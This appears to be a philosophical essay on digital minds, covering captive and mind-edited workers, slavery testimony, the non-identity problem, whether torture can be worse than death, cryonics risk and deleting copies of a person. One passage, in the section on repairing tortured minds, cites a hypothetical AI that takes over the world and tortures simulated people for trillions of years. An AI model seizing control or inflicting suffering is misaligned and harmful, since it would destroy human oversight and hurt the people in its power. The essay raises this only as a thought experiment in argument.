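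Opening the door might show whether she had really lost interest in leaving or had only buried the wish. If she had lost interest, she might look out and go back to her chess game, while a buried wish might return within the week. But even if she stayed all week, she might only be afraid to leave, as some prisoners are after a long sentence. She would also have to trust the offer, and she would have learned not to if the operator had staged false escapes before.

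### Four workers

Suppose four copies of a firm's accountant do the same dull work for ten hours a day, spend their evenings together, and are not allowed to leave.

- The resentful worker hates her captivity and thinks about escape most days.
- The resigned worker felt the same for twenty years, then gradually stopped wanting to go.
- The docile worker comes from a different scan, which the firm chose because the woman has always been happiest when someone tells her what to do.
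- The edited worker was resentful until last month, when the firm altered her mind. She now adores the ledgers and her employer.

| Worker | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful | Worthwhile if her evenings outweigh her anger and boredom | Her strongest wish goes unmet, but others may be worth living for | Has friends and knowledge, lacks freedom |
| Resigned | Probably better, unless she has gone numb | Better if only her present wishes count | No freer than before, and may have lost her ambitions |
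| Docile | Good if she enjoys the work and isn't merely uncomplaining | Good, as long as she understands her situation | Lacks freedom, though she may have most other things on the list |
| Edited | Probably the best of the four | Excellent by her present wishes, poor by her old ones | Has pleasure, but has lost her freedom of mind as well |

So the docile copy isn't strictly a copy of the same accountant. The firm couldn't get that temperament from the original accountant without an edit, so it had to find another person.

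All three theorists could say that each of these lives is worth continuing, at least while the evenings are good, but they disagree about which is best. A hedonist would usually rank the edited worker's life highest and the resentful worker's lowest, so he would have to accept that the edit was good for the worker, whether or not he thought the firm had a right to make it. An objective-list theorist could reverse that order because the resentful worker at least sees her situation clearly.

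If we asked the women to settle this, the resentful worker would almost certainly refuse the edit and say that she would rather be angry than be turned into someone who loves her captor. The edited worker would refuse just as sincerely to go back. Her refusal deserves less weight as a verdict on the edit, because the firm produced it, whereas the resentful worker reached hers by thinking about what had happened to her. But the edited worker's refusal still matters a great deal in deciding what to do now. Undoing the edit by force would mean altering her mind against her will a second time, and she might find the result unbearable.

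Her contentment can't excuse the firm either. If it could, an employer could get rid of any complaint by editing whoever made it.

### How enslaved people valued their lives

Enslaved people left a good deal of evidence about whether they thought their lives worth living. The evidence is mixed, and the same person often felt both ways.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* that he had often wished himself dead. He had no doubt that he would have killed himself "but for the hope of being free". His life turned out to be worth continuing, largely because of the years after he escaped. A captive with some chance of rescue therefore has a reason for hope, but Douglass's example gives little reason to think that a life spent entirely in captivity would be worth living.

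Harriet Jacobs hid for nearly seven years in a crawlspace above her grandmother's storeroom in North Carolina, where she couldn't stand upright. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), she says she would have chosen this over her life as a slave, even though white people considered that life easy. She had sometimes wished that her baby son would die rather than grow up enslaved. But when he fell dangerously ill, she prayed for his life more earnestly than she had ever wished for his death. Right after describing this, she writes that death is better than slavery. Her account doesn't give a single verdict on whether a life in slavery is worth living.

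In his 1789 memoir, Olaudah Equiano says that he longed to die aboard a slave ship and refused to eat. The crew flogged him for refusing, and he says he would have jumped overboard if he could have got over the nets. Some historians doubt that he made this voyage himself, but other records confirm that crews used nets and forced captives to eat. Equiano later bought his freedom and became a well-known campaigner against the slave trade. If his account is true, the flogging kept him alive and he would later have been glad of that, though the crew deserve no credit because they were protecting their cargo.

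Suicide figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman pointed out in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that the 1850 US census recorded a lower suicide rate among enslaved people than among white people. But the figures depended on what owners noticed and chose to report. Many enslaved people also thought suicide was a sin or had children who needed them, and strong reasons like these can keep a person from killing herself even when she gets very little out of being alive.

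Resistance to slavery is better evidence of how bad slavery was than of whether enslaved people's lives were worth living. People who ran away risked whipping, sale or death, so they clearly valued freedom highly. After emancipation, many freed families in the American South worked much shorter hours and refused to return to gang labour. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson himself points out that humans can feel terrible pain and still live long, productive lives and have children. A worker's survival or output is therefore weak evidence that her life is going well.

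Even direct testimony depends on who is asking. In the 1930s, the American government paid interviewers to record the memories of more than two thousand formerly enslaved people. One of them, Susan Hamlin of Charleston, gave a white interviewer a fairly kind account of her former owner, but told a Black interviewer about whippings and about parents crying as traders sold their families apart. A digital worker speaking to a visitor approved by her operator would have far more to fear than Hamlin did.

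The people who survived to give testimony are also not a fair sample. Many others died on the ships or in their first years on the plantations, and in much of the Caribbean deaths outnumbered births for generations. Survivors often had to make their own reasons for living, through families, religion and friendships that owners could break up at any time. If their lives were worth living, they deserve the credit for it. Slavery made those lives worse, and owners can't defend it by pointing to the good that enslaved people managed to preserve.

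### If the alternative was never to exist

An operator might also argue, "She has a life worth living, and I would never have started her if I couldn't put her to work. So what has she lost?" This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. In the usual examples, an action seems wrong because of what it does to someone who would never have existed without it.

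Bales explains how the problem could be used to defend creating willing servants. If we didn't create a servant, we might create nobody, or a being with such different desires that it would be somebody else. So the servant isn't worse off than it would otherwise have been. If an action can be wrong only when it leaves someone worse off on balance, creating the servant can't be wrong.

Bales rejects that last principle, using an everyday example. A husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the toilet, because he thinks she should eat something healthier. She may end up no worse off, but he still shouldn't have done it. A defender of the principle could answer that losing the choice was itself a harm to her. But Bales can reply that even if the meal made up for that harm, the husband still seems to have overstepped.

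Gregory Kavka describes a more serious case, in which a couple who weren't planning to have children have one so that they can sell it into slavery. The child's life will be worth living, and the child wouldn't exist without the sale. Kavka thinks the couple act wrongly, and so does nearly everyone who hears the story. Doran Smolkin's explanation is that you can wrong someone by bringing her into existence if her life will lack one of the central goods people need to flourish, such as autonomy.

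By itself, Smolkin's account might seem to imply that enslaved parents do wrong by having children. Bales answers that people have a strong right to have and raise children. He also suspects that the account should apply only when the creator is responsible for what the life lacks. Enslaved parents aren't responsible for their child's lack of freedom, but Kavka's couple are, and so is the operator.

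The operator has an even weaker excuse than Kavka's couple, because the person he started already had a mind before he put her to work. In Parfit's cases, the same person could not have had the better life, because a couple who waited a few months to conceive would have had a different child. But an operator with a stored scan can start the same woman in a locked office or in a house she is free to leave. If he says she would never have existed without the work, that is only because he wasn't willing to pay for her to live freely.

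The excuse works better for a servant designed from scratch, since there may be no way to create that servant without the wish to serve. Even then, it applies only to the decision to create her. Once she exists, the computer's owner can let her go. If he keeps her at work, he can't claim that the alternative was for her never to have lived.

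## Could torture ever be worse than permanent death?

Unlike a worker who has bad days but good evenings, a digital person under constant torture would have no good hours to weigh against her suffering. Most people would say she could suffer so much that she would be better off dead. But some think no amount of torture could be worse than permanent death, because a tortured person might still recover.

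The strongest statement of this view comes from RomanS, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In a discussion there of why nobody had managed to emulate a worm's brain, another reader warned that mind uploading could cause suffering on a vast scale. RomanS replied that it could also end involuntary death, which he thought mattered far more. He collected his arguments in *A fate worse than death*, where he says he would prefer billions of years of torture, followed by repair, to dying for good. He also thinks we should press a hypothetical button that would save one life but condemn seven billion people to the worst possible torture for 100 billion years.

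His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can ever repair permanent death.
2. With enough time and technology, somebody could repair any damage that suffering does.
3. A harm that nobody can repair is worse than any harm that somebody can.

If all three are true, no suffering is as bad as permanent death. The nearest view in academic philosophy is Thomas Nagel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel says death is always an evil, because continued life always makes good things accessible. That is a weaker claim, since death could always be an evil even if some suffering were worse.

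### Would anyone repair her?

Someone who could repair a tortured mind might never do it. A commenter on *A fate worse than death* describes an AI that takes over the world and simulates people in great pain for trillions of years, until the universe can no longer power its computers and the people all die. RomanS answered that this is much like the AI killing everybody at once, since everyone ends up dead. He even thought it slightly better, because the AI might change its mind before then. The commenter would much rather die immediately, for the same reason that they would rather enjoy a trillion years and then die than die now. This is a good answer, because if only the ending counted, a long and happy life would be no better than dying tonight.

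RomanS also compares permanent death with suffering that eventually ends. But if an operator never releases his captive and nobody else rescues her, her suffering is as permanent as death. We could just as easily compare permanent suffering with temporary death, such as deletion followed by a restart from a backup, and the suffering would come out worse.

Another commenter points out that a society able to undo a million years of torture might also be able to bring back the dead. RomanS replies that it might manage to repair a badly damaged mind but not one that has vanished from the universe. This is fair, since nobody can rebuild a mind when nothing of it remains. But torture could destroy much of a mind too. If the operator has a backup from before the torture, deleting the captive would not be permanent death, but without one, her rescuers would have to work with what is left. RomanS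 accepts that torture which permanently destroyed a mind would count as permanent death, so his claim covers only torture that leaves enough of the victim to repair.

### How many good years would she need?

Suppose somebody does rescue her after a million years of torture. If each of those years scored −100, on a scale where an ordinary good year scores +1, her total would be −100 million. She would then need 100 million good years to do as well as if she had died on the first day.

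That sum is correct only if her release is certain. Suppose instead she has a 50% chance of release after a million years, and otherwise suffers for another million and then dies. The expected value of her suffering is then −150 million, and she has only half a chance of the good years, so they would have to last 300 million years to make up for it.

At these rates, each bad year must be balanced by 100 good ones. After the 100 billion years of torture in RomanS's example, each victim would need ten trillion good years, about 700 times the present age of the universe. Several of his readers object that the universe probably won't support conscious life for ever. One adds that saving a life only postpones death, so pressing the button gives somebody perhaps 80 more years. RomanS replies that we know too little physics to predict what will happen trillions of years from now. He may be right,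 but that doesn't justify counting on unlimited time, and in an unlimited future the torture could also go on for ever.

A society that could repair her might also give her a much better life than ours. If each year were worth +100, she would break even after only a million years. This possibility helps RomanS's argument more than anything he says about permanence, but it changes his claim from torture can never be worse than death to the future will probably be good enough to make up for the torture.

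One commenter tried exponential discounting, in which each year counts for slightly less than the year before, so that even an endless future has a finite value. At a discount of 0.1% a year, an endless life at +1 would make up for just under ten years at −100. It would make up for a million such years only if the discount were below about one part in 100 million a year. RomanS could reasonably refuse to discount at all, but he would then need an enormous number of good years to actually happen.

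All this treats the good years as compensation for the torture. RomanS sometimes writes as if repair would remove the harm altogether, which is a much stronger claim. A dentist can repair a tooth, but he can't undo last night's toothache. In that sense suffering is as irreversible as death. An operator could erase the victim's memory of the torture, but whether that would change how bad it was depends on whose suffering it is once nobody remembers it.

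Repair might also do harm. Another commenter argues that extreme suffering changes people and that these changes become a core part of who they are. Removing the changes, or replacing the person with an earlier version of herself, might therefore amount to killing the person who was tortured. Survivors of terrible experiences do often feel that those experiences made them who they are, though many would still want to be rid of the nightmares.

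### Is a permanent harm always worse?

We can't judge how bad a harm is from its permanence alone, because some permanent harms are trivial. If you burn your only photograph of a great-aunt, it is gone for good, but you would burn it without hesitation to avoid a month of agony from which you would fully recover.

The permanence of death is a reason for caution, because a captive who stays alive might still get free. Whether that chance justifies waiting depends on how likely it is, how much she suffers in the meantime, and how long she would live well afterwards. If her yearly chance of release is 1%, and a year of torture counts as −100 and a good year as +1, she would need about 10,000 good years afterwards to justify the wait. She should hold on if she has good reason to expect that many, but if she is likely to get only fifty, the finality of death doesn't make waiting worthwhile.

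RomanS's everyday examples are more convincing than his general principle because help is available in them. If a child is drowning, we pull her out before worrying about how cold she is. If a cancer patient is in great pain, RomanS would rather doctors cured him, or gave him painkillers and froze him until a cure existed, than killed him to end the pain. Most people would agree about the cure, at least. But unlike the patient's doctors, who want to help him, the captive's operator is causing the pain.

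RomanS predicts that any theory on which suffering can be worse than death will turn out to be inconsistent. He argues that if being dead has zero value, people should be as willing to die as to touch their nose, which also has zero value. A commenter answers that this confuses the value of being dead with the value of dying. Someone with good years ahead loses them by dying but loses nothing by touching her nose. This answers the objection, and deprivation theorists use the same reasoning to explain why death usually harms us.

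RomanS's view may be consistent, but its consequences are hard to accept. If no amount of suffering can outweigh one permanent death, we should prefer everyone in the universe being in agony for ever to an extra 0.00000000000001 chance that one person will die. One of his readers asks whether we would also have to keep everybody in padded rooms for life, in case they tripped and died of a head injury.

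Sotala and Gloor observe that several countries allow voluntary euthanasia and that people with various conditions have chosen it. They treat this as evidence that some lives are worse than death, at least in the judgement of the people living them. RomanS, however, says that if he ever begged for death, others should conclude that his brain needed repair. He has a point about some people, since despair can distort judgement. But he would dismiss every such plea in advance, so no victim's testimony could count against his view, even that of a clear-headed prisoner who is right that nobody will come to the rescue.

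### Could anything make up for torture?

If we judge a life by adding up the good and bad in it, torture is worse than death when too little good follows to outweigh it. Some philosophers go further and say that certain kinds of pain are so bad that no later happiness could make up for them, even if the victim escaped and lived happily for a billion years.

This view is a form of suffering-focused ethics, which gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor find the idea that nothing can counterbalance torture in the common belief that no number of minor pains could add up to something worse than an instant of torture. They also find it in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of a single child, and some citizens leave once they find out. The philosopher David Pearce says that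 no amount of happiness enjoyed by some could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

Mogensen, in *The weight of suffering* (2022), sets out an argument for a similar conclusion about whole populations. It relies on two main claims, along with some more technical assumptions:

- Enough terrible lives are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy people we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough people whose lives are not worth living.

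Suppose we add a trillion happy people to the world. If we also add enough people whose lives are slightly bad, the world is worse than if we had added nobody. The same is true if we replace the slightly bad lives with enough terrible ones. This reasoning works for any number of happy people, so there must be some depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can compensate for.

Someone who simply adds up welfare will reject the first claim, because enough slightly bad lives would be worse in total than any number of terrible ones. That answer is consistent, but few people would comfortably accept its implication that enough barely disappointing lives would be worse than a world full of torture victims.

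In *Summary: The weight of suffering*, Southan explains that the view Mogensen considers is about well-being "experienced by others". Making a child suffer so that a city can be happy seems much worse than making her suffer for her own later happiness, as parents do when they agree to a painful operation. So to show that torture can be worse than death whatever happens afterwards, Mogensen's argument would have to apply to years within a single life. Perhaps it does, since we might think that a long enough agony is worse than any number of slightly bad years, and that enough slightly bad years could outweigh any number of good ones. But these claims are less convincing about one person than about a population, because someone who lives through both the agony and the good years can look back and judge whether the agony was worth it.

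In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned about two-thirds of Dax Cowart's body. Doctors gave him excruciating treatment for more than a year while he begged them to let him die. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy. But he still insisted that the doctors should have respected his refusal, and said he wouldn't want anyone to force him through the treatment again even if he knew how well his life would turn out. His judgment is better evidence for the suffering-focused view than most thought experiments, because he knew both the pain and the life that followed. It isn't decisive, because much of his complaint was that the doctors had overruled him, and he was glad to be alive.

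People who have only imagined such pain are often more willing to accept it. In *The non painless upload*, readers consider whether they would press a button to upload their minds if the process were agonising but a very long life followed. One says he would, as long as that life lasted far longer than 1,000 years. He might change his mind a minute after pressing the button and change it back a century later, and it isn't obvious which judgement we should trust.

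Another suffering-focused view holds that happiness cannot compensate for any suffering. As Sotala and Gloor describe it, pleasure is good only because it distracts us from cravings, worries and discomfort, and the best possible state is one in which nothing bothers us. The idea has a long history in Buddhism and among the followers of Epicurus. If this view is true, even a billion happy years after torture could not make up for it. But the view also seems to imply that a contented person who will someday have a headache would be better off dying painlessly before it. We could avoid that conclusion by saying that death is bad for some reason other than lost happiness, but then we would have to ask whether that reason could outweigh torture.

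### Problems with a threshold

If some pain is too bad for anything to make up for it, we need to know where such pain begins. If the threshold is as low as the pain of a broken hip, a healthy woman of sixty who will break her hip at eighty would be better off dying now, despite the twenty good years in between. A threshold as high as the worst torture also causes a problem, because enough pleasant afternoons could make up for a million years of pain just below it, but nothing could make up for one second of pain very slightly worse.

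Defenders sometimes reply that extreme pain differs in kind from ordinary pain, as ice differs from water. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* points out that we can still compare the mass and temperature of ice and water. The commenter also asks whether anyone would really choose ten years of annoying pain over a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Someone who thinks excruciating pain matters more than any amount of annoying pain seems forced to choose the ten years.

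This objection is especially serious when we apply the threshold to our own lives. Anyone alive tomorrow has a much greater than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being caught in a fire or tortured. If nothing could make up for such suffering, almost all of us would be better off dying tonight. A defender of the threshold could ignore sufficiently small risks, but would then have to say how small, and why a risk slightly above that level should outweigh everything else in a person's life.

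*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* raises a related worry, that people who hold such views are open to philosophical mugging. Suppose a stranger threatens to torture a digital person on his laptop unless you hand over your savings. If preventing extreme suffering always comes first, you should pay even if there is only a tiny chance that he is telling the truth.

RomanS faces the same problem in reverse, since he would accept any amount of torture to avoid a tiny risk of permanent death. Both views run into trouble because they treat one harm as outweighing any amount of everything else. We can give extreme pain enormous weight without going that far. If a year of the worst torture scored −1 million instead of −100, even one year would be worse than death for anyone who could expect fewer than a million good years afterwards. We could still get out of bed, because a tiny risk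 of such torture wouldn't outweigh an ordinary good life.

### Should anyone preserve their brain?

Some people already have to weigh these risks. According to Story, cryonics organisations have frozen hundreds of people and thousands more plan to be frozen, at a cost of $80,000 or more that they usually pay through life insurance. If revival ever becomes possible, one way might be to scan their brains and run them as digital people.

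Robert Ettinger thought his customers had nothing to lose. In 1964 he wrote that the freezer was clearly "more attractive than the grave". In game theory terms, he was claiming that freezing *weakly dominates* burial, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If Ettinger was right, it hardly matters how small the chance of success is. The Blog of the APA's *Cryonics Survival and the Irreversibility of Death* (2024) is much more sceptical about the science but similarly argues that freezing is the only non-supernatural option after death that offers any chance of coming back.

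Ettinger's argument fails if a customer might wake in a trap, like Story's digital resident, whom a company runs at 10,000 times normal speed for 50 years and won't allow to die. If each of her 500,000 subjective years scores −1, and a good revival means a thousand years at +1, the possible outcomes look like this:

| | No revival | Good revival | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 0 | +1,000 | −500,000 |
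| Burial or cremation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Preservation is the worse choice only in the last column, but that is enough to stop it from dominating, however unlikely the trap is. Ettinger advised unhappy customers to kill themselves or be frozen again, but the company forbids both. Story adds that some miserable people who could kill themselves might be unwilling to, so revival could leave someone worse off than dead even without a trap.

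Appealing to an infinite possible gain doesn't help either. The bioethicist David Shaw, whom Story discusses, calls the potential benefits "virtually infinite" and compares cryonics to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the reward might be endless. But if a revived person could enjoy life forever, an operator could also hold her captive forever, and an infinite gain minus an infinite loss is undefined.

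If preservation is a gamble, its value depends heavily on the odds. If a good revival is worth 1,000, a 5% chance of one has an expected value of 50. If the trap is a loss of 500,000, a 0.01% chance of it has an expected loss of 50, which cancels that gain exactly.

| Chance of the trap | Expected value of preservation |
|---|---|
| 0% | +50 |
| 0.001% | +45 |
| 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1% | −450 |
| 1% | −4,950 |

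Nobody knows which row we are in. In the 2022 version of his article, Story said that the chance of a trap is definitely not zero, but that it is unclear how anyone could work it out. The result also depends heavily on the details he invented for his example. In that version, the virtual world ran at 1,000 times normal speed, so its resident suffered for 50,000 years, compared with 500,000 in the later version. At 50,000 years, the trap would have to be ten times as likely to cancel out the same chance of a good revival.

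The risk of a trap matters even to people who think that freezing will almost certainly fail, because whatever makes revival unlikely makes both good revivals and traps unlikely. If the chance of a good revival fell to 0.5% and the chance of the trap to 0.001%, the expected benefit and harm would still cancel exactly. Apart from the price, the value of the bet depends on the ratio of good revivals to traps. With these numbers, preservation is a good bet only if there would be more than 500 good revivals for every trap.

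### Are traps too unlikely to worry about?

One reason for optimism is that any society able to revive the dead would be very advanced and would probably have better morals than ours. Story replies that this might be true but nobody can be sure, and that even kind people could create a trap, for instance by banning suicide. Some of the most scientifically advanced states of the twentieth century ran concentration camps, which is another reason for caution.

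The philosopher Tena Thau was one of the few people to mention such traps before Story, who calls her answers to this optimism "more ingenious" than his own. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), she asks whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it, and argues that beneficence favors policies that promote it. She thinks respect for autonomy supports them too. The autonomy argument is persuasive for subsidies, because people who can't afford preservation don't really have a choice, but much less so for a requirement. If preservation could lead to a trap, the government would be forcing people to take a risk they might reasonably regard as worse than death.

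A different reply is that cruel people would have easier ways to find victims. Anyone who could revive a frozen brain could probably also create new workers more cheaply, so reviving people to enslave them would make little sense. This is a reasonable point about slavery, but in another of Story's cases, future researchers revive a woman because she is one of the few survivors from the twenty-first century. They study her by barbaric methods and won't let her die because she is too valuable. Scanning would also weaken the point about cost, because once somebody had scanned a frozen brain, copying the file would be cheap.

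Frozen bodies' need for upkeep may also protect the people in storage. If a war or bankruptcy stopped deliveries of liquid nitrogen, the bodies would thaw, so many of the worst futures would end in ordinary death for these people. A stored scan could survive much longer without anyone's help.

*Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* acknowledges that no precaution, such as an out-clause, can reduce the risk to zero. It adds that people alive now also face some risk of this kind, for example if somebody keeps them alive against their wishes. If we don't kill ourselves today to avoid that risk, perhaps we shouldn't refuse preservation because of it.

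But the two risks are very different in size. Suppose you have thirty good years ahead of you, worth +30. The worst a torturer could do to you with today's technology might be forty years at −100 a year, or −4,000. The chance of that would have to be about 0.75% before you would be better off dying now, and for most people it is far lower. By contrast, a 0.01% chance of Story's trap is enough to cancel the expected benefit of a good revival. A preserved person would also be exposed to the risk for much longer, and at a time when somebody might have the technology to run her. And most people who go on living get their thirty years, whereas a preserved person has, on these numbers, only a 5% chance of getting anything good.

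RomanS would presumably choose preservation whatever the odds, since it is the only protection against permanent death. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for extreme pain would refuse it if there were any chance of ending up with the barbaric researchers, but might risk the virtual world if its tedium fell short of extreme pain. Story says preservation makes sense for anyone who would prefer any future life to certain annihilation, though he finds that preference unreasonable.

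For everyone else, the value of a good revival is nearly as hard to estimate as the chance of a bad one. Story calls revival a transformative experience, meaning it would teach us what something is like and also change what we care about. His everyday example is having a first child. A couple who love travelling can't decide whether to become parents just by asking how much they would miss travelling, because parenthood may change what they want. Similarly, someone in 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them. So the +1,000 in the table is as much a guess as the probabilities.

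Different people could therefore reasonably choose differently. The LessWrong post *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?* explains why its author decided to ask for cremation, but accepts that preservation might suit someone who fears death more or has strong reasons to expect revival in a good future. One reader of RomanS's essay, who has stage IV cancer, would vastly prefer death to being frozen because of the danger from advanced AI, and had felt that way for many years before the diagnosis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on that danger, has suggested that people who don't sign up have stopped believing their lives are valuable. That is unfair to this reader, who could value life highly and still not want to entrust it to whoever controls the frozen body two centuries from now.

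## What is lost when a copy is destroyed?

To compare a life with death, we need to know when somebody has died. This is often unclear with digital people, because an operator can delete one running copy of a person while another continues.

Suppose Nora, a digital person of forty, translates contracts for a living. At nine one morning, her operator starts 1,000 copies of her. Each translates for an hour, and at ten he painlessly deletes them all. Nora herself spends the hour reading in her garden and lives for another fifty years. Did 1,000 people die at ten o'clock? Did Nora just miss out on 1,000 hours of memories, about six weeks' worth? Or did almost nothing happen, as when someone closes windows on a screen?

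When someone dies, the years she would otherwise have lived are lost, and so are any memories that only she had. Each copy has one hour of memories that Nora doesn't share, so destroying all 1,000 copies loses 1,000 hours of memories. But if each copy could have lived for another fifty years, 50,000 years of future life are also lost, more than 400,000 times as much. So the size of the loss depends mostly on whether Nora's future can stand in for the futures her copies don't get, as it plainly could if the copies were Nora.

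### Are the copies Nora?

Some philosophers hold that you will be the same person tomorrow because the same body, or enough of the same living brain, will still be there. Animalists such as Eric Olson think that each of us is a human animal and lasts only as long as that animal does. Olson observes that a person in a computer might be human psychologically but not biologically. People who expect to become that person by uploading rely on the common assumption that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity.

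If animalists are right, Nora is not the woman whose brain a clinic once scanned. But that doesn't tell us how she is related to her copies, because neither she nor they are animals. The hardware that runs her is the closest thing she has to a brain. If being the same person required staying on the same hardware, each copy running on a separate machine would be a separate person, and the operator would have killed 1,000 people. But he would also kill Nora whenever he moved her to another server, as data centres often do with running programs. Neither she nor her friends could tell that she had been moved, which is a good reason to doubt that the move would kill her.

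According to a psychological theory, a later person is Nora if memories, character and intentions link that person to Nora as she is now, so moving her does no harm. But the same links connect Nora to each of the 1,000 copies, who all remember her breakfast. If these links are enough to make someone Nora, then every copy is Nora, and they are all the same person as each other. That can't be right, because at half past nine one copy is struggling with an indemnity clause while another sits in the garden.

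The usual fix is to require that the chain not branch, so that a person continues only if she has a single successor. But this rule implies that Nora stopped existing at nine o'clock, when the copies started, although nobody had touched her, and that she would have survived if the other computers had failed to start. Another fix is to count only the successor with the most direct link to the person's past. This is easier to apply to a biological person than to software, since two instances of a running program may differ only in their labels.

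### Does it matter whether they are?

Derek Parfit thought that this was the wrong thing to worry about. The argument in Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, runs roughly as follows:

1. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would survive.
2. People have survived the loss of half their brain. So you would also survive if the surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other, assuming that either half could do the work of both.
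3. Now suppose they put one half into each of two bodies. Each of the resulting people has your memories and character, and is related to you exactly as the single survivor would have been.
4. You can't be both of them, because they are two people, who might play tennis or fight a duel. Nor does anything make you one of them rather than the other. So neither of them is you.
5. Yet this isn't as bad as dying. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
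6. What we care about in survival must therefore be something other than identity, and the best candidate is psychological continuity, which can branch.

One critic accused Parfit of assuming what he set out to prove. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, replied that he had relied only on the original person's relation to each resulting person being the same in itself whether one half of the brain survives or both do. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, thinks the argument still fails to refute the belief Parfit was arguing against, that what matters in surviving to some future time is being identical with someone alive then. Gustafsson offers a revised argument that he thinks succeeds.

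Another of Parfit's stories is closer to Nora's case. A traveller often uses a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. One day a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, and he learns he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. The replica has all the traveller's drafts and intentions, so he can finish it just as well. Parfit concludes that the dying man's situation is much less bad than it seems, because being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

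At 9.59 each of the 1,000 copies is in that traveller's position, with Nora as the replica. Nora loves the same people and will finish the same book, so each copy loses an hour and keeps nearly everything else that matters. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb say the lesson is that I can have as much reason for special concern about a copy who isn't me as about my own future. So if Nora would hate to spend a year locked in an office, she should be just as reluctant to start a copy who will have to.

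The traveller finds all this only a little consoling, since he will soon "lose consciousness, forever". Nothing that a copy thinks after nine o'clock reaches Nora. If the copy works out how to answer a difficult letter from her sister, Nora will have to work it out again. The link between them runs back to their shared past and then forward along Nora's life. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation that matters holds between branches as well as along them. But the article treats this as a problem for Parfit, partly because such a relation may not be what people ordinarily mean by survival.

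*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a further difficulty about uploading in general, which also applies when an operator comforts a copy by telling her that she will live on as Nora. This makes sense only if being Nora is just a matter of having a certain pattern of memories and character. But Parfit argued that if identity is only that, personal survival doesn't matter in the way we thought, so the copy may have been hoping for a kind of survival that nobody ever gets.

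### Branches, books and new people

Michael Cerullo takes a different approach, called branching identity, which *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* also defends. On this view, a person can continue in more than one place, so before nine o'clock Nora should expect her stream of consciousness to carry on in the garden and at each of the 1,000 desks.

Cerullo's main evidence comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In Parfit's simplified version of the experiments, such a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked which colour he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. One stream of consciousness seems to have become two, but Parfit thinks we could equally say that the patient has one divided mind or two minds, because these are just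 two descriptions of the same facts. The patients therefore show that consciousness can divide, but not that one person can become two people and be both of them.

Branching identity is more comforting for Nora at 8.59 than for a copy at 9.59. Cerullo recommends a kind of uploading that destroys the brain, because otherwise the biological person would be left behind and still die. That advice makes sense only if something bad happens when a branch ends. So someone who accepts his theory can say that almost nothing is lost when a copy is deleted in her first second, but not that this is always true.

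In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) explains why people's feelings change at the moment of copying. He distinguishes between the self we experience from moment to moment and the much larger self that consists of our memories, skills and habits. He thinks only the larger self is unique to each of us. In his thought experiment, John knows that a machine is about to copy him and that a researcher will then stick a pin into one of the two Johns. Before the copying, John sees no reason to care which of them gets the pin, although he would rather neither did. Afterwards, each John is afraid only if the pin is coming for him.

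Once there are two Johns, each has his own arm, and it is sensible for each to care which arm gets the pin. Hayworth instead concludes that people are illogical about the self. The same reasoning applies to deletion. At 8.59 Nora might sincerely agree that it makes no difference which of the 1,001 carries on, but an hour later it could matter a great deal to all of them.

Deletion looks least serious if a person is more like a novel than like a particular copy of it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that there could then be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* also allows people to branch, by distinguishing a type from its tokens, as one word can appear many times on a page. On this view, deleting Nora's copies is like pulping 1,000 paperbacks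 while the novel stays in print. The comparison works well for copies that never run, but a copy that runs begins to form memories that the others lack, and these can be lost when it is deleted.

The opposite extreme is the view that each copy is a new person from her first moment, with a full set of memories of things that happened to someone else. On this view, the operator created 1,000 people at nine o'clock and killed them at ten. Each was only an hour old but had the mind and plans of a forty-year-old woman, and each lost the same fifty years that Nora would have lost by dying.

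Parfit's story of a physics exam counts against this view. A student who can disconnect the halves of his brain at will divides his mind for ten minutes, tries a different calculation with each hand, then reunites his mind and remembers doing both. If every new stream of experience were a new person, two people might have come into existence and died during the exam, each wrongly thinking that he was the student. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and so would most people. But Nora's case is different because she never receives her copies' memories. If the operator could add each copy's hour to what Nora remembers, it would be much harder to say that 1,000 people had died.

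Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, give another argument against the idea that a copy is "just a copy". Many people think you would survive if tiny machines replaced your neurons one at a time, but not if a clinic destroyed your brain and built another from a scan. Wiley and Koene argue that the speed of replacement shouldn't matter, and that replacing every neuron at once can produce exactly the same artificial brain as scanning and rebuilding. So you survive either all of these procedures or none of them. The argument is strong when the original brain is gone, but they deliberately leave aside most of the problems that arise when it survives, as Nora's does.

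### From an hour to thirty years

The theories differ most about very short lives. Suppose the operator runs the copies for a year or thirty years before deleting them, or runs them for an hour but then deletes Nora and every backup as well.

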